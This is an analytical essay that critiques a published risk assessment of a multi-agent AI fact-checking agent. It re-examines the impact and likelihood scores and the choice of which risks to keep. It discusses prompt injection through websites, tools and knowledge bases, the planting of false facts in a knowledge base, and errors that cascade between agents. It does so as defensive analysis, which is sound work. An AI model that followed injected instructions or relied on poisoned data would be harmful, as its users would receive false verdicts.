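The assessors multiply impact by likelihood and keep a risk only if the result is higher than 3 × 3. Of the 35 risks, 17 are baseline risks and 18 come from the system's capabilities. Six pass the threshold:

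| Risk | Impact × likelihood | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| The model is easily fooled by injected instructions | 4 × 4 = 16 | Clean the inputs, or allow only ASCII characters |
| Tools accept inputs without checking them | 4 × 5 = 20 | Reject inputs in the wrong format; neutralise user text before it enters a command |
| Websites contain injected instructions | 4 × 5 = 20 | Filter web text; use structured search instead of copying whole pages |
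| Internal data or files contain injected instructions | 4 × 4 = 16 | Validate new data; filter inputs; scan unknown files |
| The verdict contains made-up facts | 4 × 4 = 16 | Retrieve evidence; warn users; help them compare the answer with its source |
| The search returns unreliable websites | 5 × 4 = 20 | Prefer trusted websites; require several sources for some claims |

The other 29 risks score 6 or less, and 11 of them get the lowest possible score of 1. No risk scores between 6 and 16, so any threshold from 6 to 15 would have kept the same six. The selection therefore depended on the scores, not on the exact threshold. A gap this wide could mean that the important risks were obvious, or that the assessors had a view of which risks mattered before they scored them.

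Four of the six concern prompt injection, which makes sense for an agent that reads the open web. Some of the controls look weak. ASCII covers the plain English alphabet, digits and common punctuation, so the limit would stop instructions hidden in unusual characters but not those written in ordinary English. It would also shut out claims in Chinese and Tamil, two of Singapore's four official languages. The fact checker already works by retrieving evidence, so retrieval adds little as a safeguard against made-up facts.

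Anyone can make these criticisms because GovTech Singapore published the reasoning behind its scores. If the table had contained only numbers, a reader could not have told whether a score of 6 was carefully chosen. The assessors also name three residual risks instead of declaring the system safe, and they plan to start with small pilots in which experts check the agent's verdicts.

### Two ways of measuring harm

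The assessors treat a wrong verdict as serious in some rows. Made-up facts get an impact of 4 because they "directly undermine the system's core purpose", and unreliable websites get a 5 for much the same reason. In other rows, the assessors treat a wrong verdict as moderate because nobody is injured and no money is lost. A model trained on biased or poisoned data gets a 3 because the impact is "limited to information accuracy", and a prompt that fails to separate the system's instructions from the user's text also gets a 3.

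The assessors could defend either measure. By the scale above, a wrong verdict that an officer notices the same day might rate a 2, and one that reaches a public health announcement might rate a 4 or 5. But they need to use the same measure throughout. If they lowered the impact of made-up facts to 2, that risk would score 8 and they would drop it.

The assessors underrate traceability in the same way. They give the difficulty of reconstructing how several agents reached a decision an impact of 2, because this "doesn't pose serious safety risks". For a fact checker, an untraceable verdict is a large part of what can go wrong, because an officer who can't see where a verdict came from can't tell whether it is well founded or correct only by chance.

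Four of the low scores depend partly on users noticing problems or checking for themselves. For example, erratic behaviour gets an impact of 2 because users can verify claims "if suspicious of results". But users have little reason to suspect a fluent false verdict, and people who had time to check every claim would have less need for the agent. Reviewers of agents missed many errors in experiments, so the assessors should have recorded user checking as a separate safeguard and tested it.

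### One knowledge base, two likelihoods

The assessors score two attacks on the internal knowledge base very differently. They give planting a false fact an impact of 3 and a likelihood of 2, for a score of 6, and drop it from the assessment. They give planting an instruction to the agent a 4 on both scales, for a score of 16, and keep it.

Both attacks require write access to the knowledge base, which an attacker has if users can add content to it. A false fact is probably easier to get past the defences than an injected command, because a filter can look for text that resembles a command, while a wrong date looks like any other date. A false fact can also work when the model follows its instructions, because its designers set it up to rely on the knowledge base.

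The assessors justify the lower score by saying that checking against the web gives some protection. It may, but they also say that the Evidence Assessor decides whether to search the internet or the knowledge base, so some claims may never be checked against the web. The assessors also score the web's unreliability at 20.

One of the controls they chose for planted instructions, validating new data, could also help against planted facts, but only if it included checking whether the data were true. Scanning a file for hidden commands would not reveal a false statement.

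### Errors passed from agent to agent

The assessors also give a score of 3 × 2 = 6 to early mistakes that later agents trust and magnify, because having several agents provides "some redundancy and cross-checking opportunities". Yet in the fourth step they list this risk, "cascading hallucination", as one of the three key residual risks. They call it particularly likely for novel or complex claims and warn that cross-checking may not catch it.

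The assessment kept made-up facts as a risk, and this could be counted as part of the remaining risk. But the controls for made-up facts mostly concern the final answer, and an error can enter much earlier. Suppose a user submits the true claim that a ministry does not recommend a certain vaccine for children under two. The Answer Decomposer shortens this to "the ministry does not recommend the vaccine for children". The Web Searcher finds a real recommendation for older children, and the Evidence Assessor correctly judges the shortened claim to be false. The user is then told that the true claim is false, with a link to a genuine source that seems to prove it.

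The assessors had dropped the risk, so they gave it no controls of its own in the third step. In the fourth step, they propose to collect users' feedback and check it against the system's internal reasoning, but few users in the vaccine example would have reason to complain.

The assessment has no row for a related failure. The Check-worthy Assessor might skip a false claim because it looks trivial, and a user who sees no objection may assume that the whole text passed. Applying the guide word "no" to this agent's task would have revealed the problem.

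### Re-scoring two of the dropped risks

The assessors' own reasoning, applied consistently, gives a different result. A planted fact should have an impact of 4, like a made-up fact, because both lead to a false verdict. If users can add to the knowledge base, the likelihood of a planted fact should start at 4, like that of a planted instruction. Subtracting one point for the web check leaves a likelihood of 3.

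Errors passed along the pipeline should also have an impact of 4. A likelihood of 3 seems fair, since the assessors expect these errors mainly with difficult claims. Khoo and colleagues' research agent has a similar design, but they scored its cascading errors 4 for both likelihood and impact because its agents don't have to check one another's statements.

The newer guidance also replaces the multiplied threshold with separate minimums. It suggests that government bodies keep any risk that scores at least 4 on impact, or at least 3 on both impact and likelihood. Catastrophic risks are then kept even if they are rare, whereas a threshold on the multiplied score could exclude them.

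| Dropped risk | Original score | New score | Kept if it must exceed 9? | Kept under the newer rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted facts, if users can add content | 3 × 2 = 6 | 4 × 3 = 12 | Yes | Yes |
| Planted facts, if only trusted staff can | 3 × 2 = 6 | 4 × 2 = 8 | No | Yes |
| Errors passed along the pipeline | 3 × 2 = 6 | 4 × 3 = 12 | Yes | Yes |

The middle row best supports the original decision. But if only trusted staff can add content, the score for planted instructions should also fall to 4 × 2 = 8, and the assessors should have dropped that risk too. Under the old rule, one of the two decisions has to change whichever assumption is right. With the original scores, the new rule selects the same six risks that the assessors kept, because no others have an impact of 4 or more.

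If users could add content, eight risks would need controls instead of six. To guard against planted facts, the developers could record who added each entry and require a second source before the agent uses it as evidence. Khoo and colleagues' controls already include logging the source of every change to an agent's memory. To catch errors in the pipeline, the developers could give the Evidence Assessor the user's original text along with the shortened claim. The register also includes a check that messages between agents have the right format, but the shortened vaccine claim would pass it.

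### Likelihoods without rates

The assessors cite no measured rate for any of the 35 likelihood scores. They give made-up facts a 4, which the newer scale defines as "likely to occur". If officers checked 50 claims a week (an invented figure), an error rate of one in ten would produce 260 false verdicts a year, while one in a thousand would produce two or three. Both rates might reasonably count as likely, but an agency would respond to them very differently.

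A fact checker's accuracy is unusually easy to measure, because developers can test it on claims whose answers they already know. *Development and Validation of a Multi-Agent AI Pipeline* describes a three-agent system for checking claims about tobacco and sets out to compare it with expert reviewers. The Singapore developers could make the same kind of comparison in their pilots. If they saved what each agent passed to the next, they could also see where errors begin and replace the guess about pipeline errors with a count.

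The agency has instead made scoring faster. *ARCvisor* (Foo, Khoo and Lee, 2025) describes a tool in which a language model proposes scores and the reasons for them, and people review the result. In a small internal pilot, users rated its accuracy at 4.4 out of 5, and all of them said it cut the time by more than half. The accuracy rating reflects whether the scores seemed right to users, which is weaker evidence than a comparison with real errors. The phrase "limited to information accuracy" also seems reasonable when it is not compared with the other rows.

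### The likely defence

GovTech Singapore calls its examples "stylised", and its *About the ARC Framework* offers the lists of risks for reference only. Khoo and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet evaluated the framework empirically. These caveats are a good answer to the complaint about likelihoods, because an example meant to teach four steps doesn't need measured error rates. They are a weaker answer to the complaint about inconsistent scores, because developers learn how to score from examples. GovTech Singapore recommends giving developers templates and examples from pilot projects for this purpose.

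The agency could also argue that scores are supposed to depend on context. A made-up fact matters more at a law firm than in a companion chatbot, and IMDA likewise treats a knowledge base that trusted staff maintain as less exposed than the open web. Organisations are meant to adapt the framework before they use it, although GovTech Singapore's *Implementing the ARC Framework* says this is "not strictly necessary". But context doesn't explain why the same false verdict from the same system has an impact of 3 in one row and 4 in another.

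The fact checker is also for internal use, which the assessors mention in three rows. This justifies a low score for offensive language, which only a few officers would see. Internal use does less to contain a false verdict, because officers pass on what they learn. In GovTech Singapore's *What is Responsible AI?* (2025), a data scientist describes how an officer could get a quick answer from a different agent "before going back to their bosses". GovTech keeps a person involved in every AI-assisted decision that affects citizens, but that person may be relying on the false verdict.

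The assessors could have found most of these inconsistencies by sorting the 35 rows by outcome before applying the threshold. They would then have seen all the rows that end in a false verdict together, and would have had to justify any difference in their impact scores.
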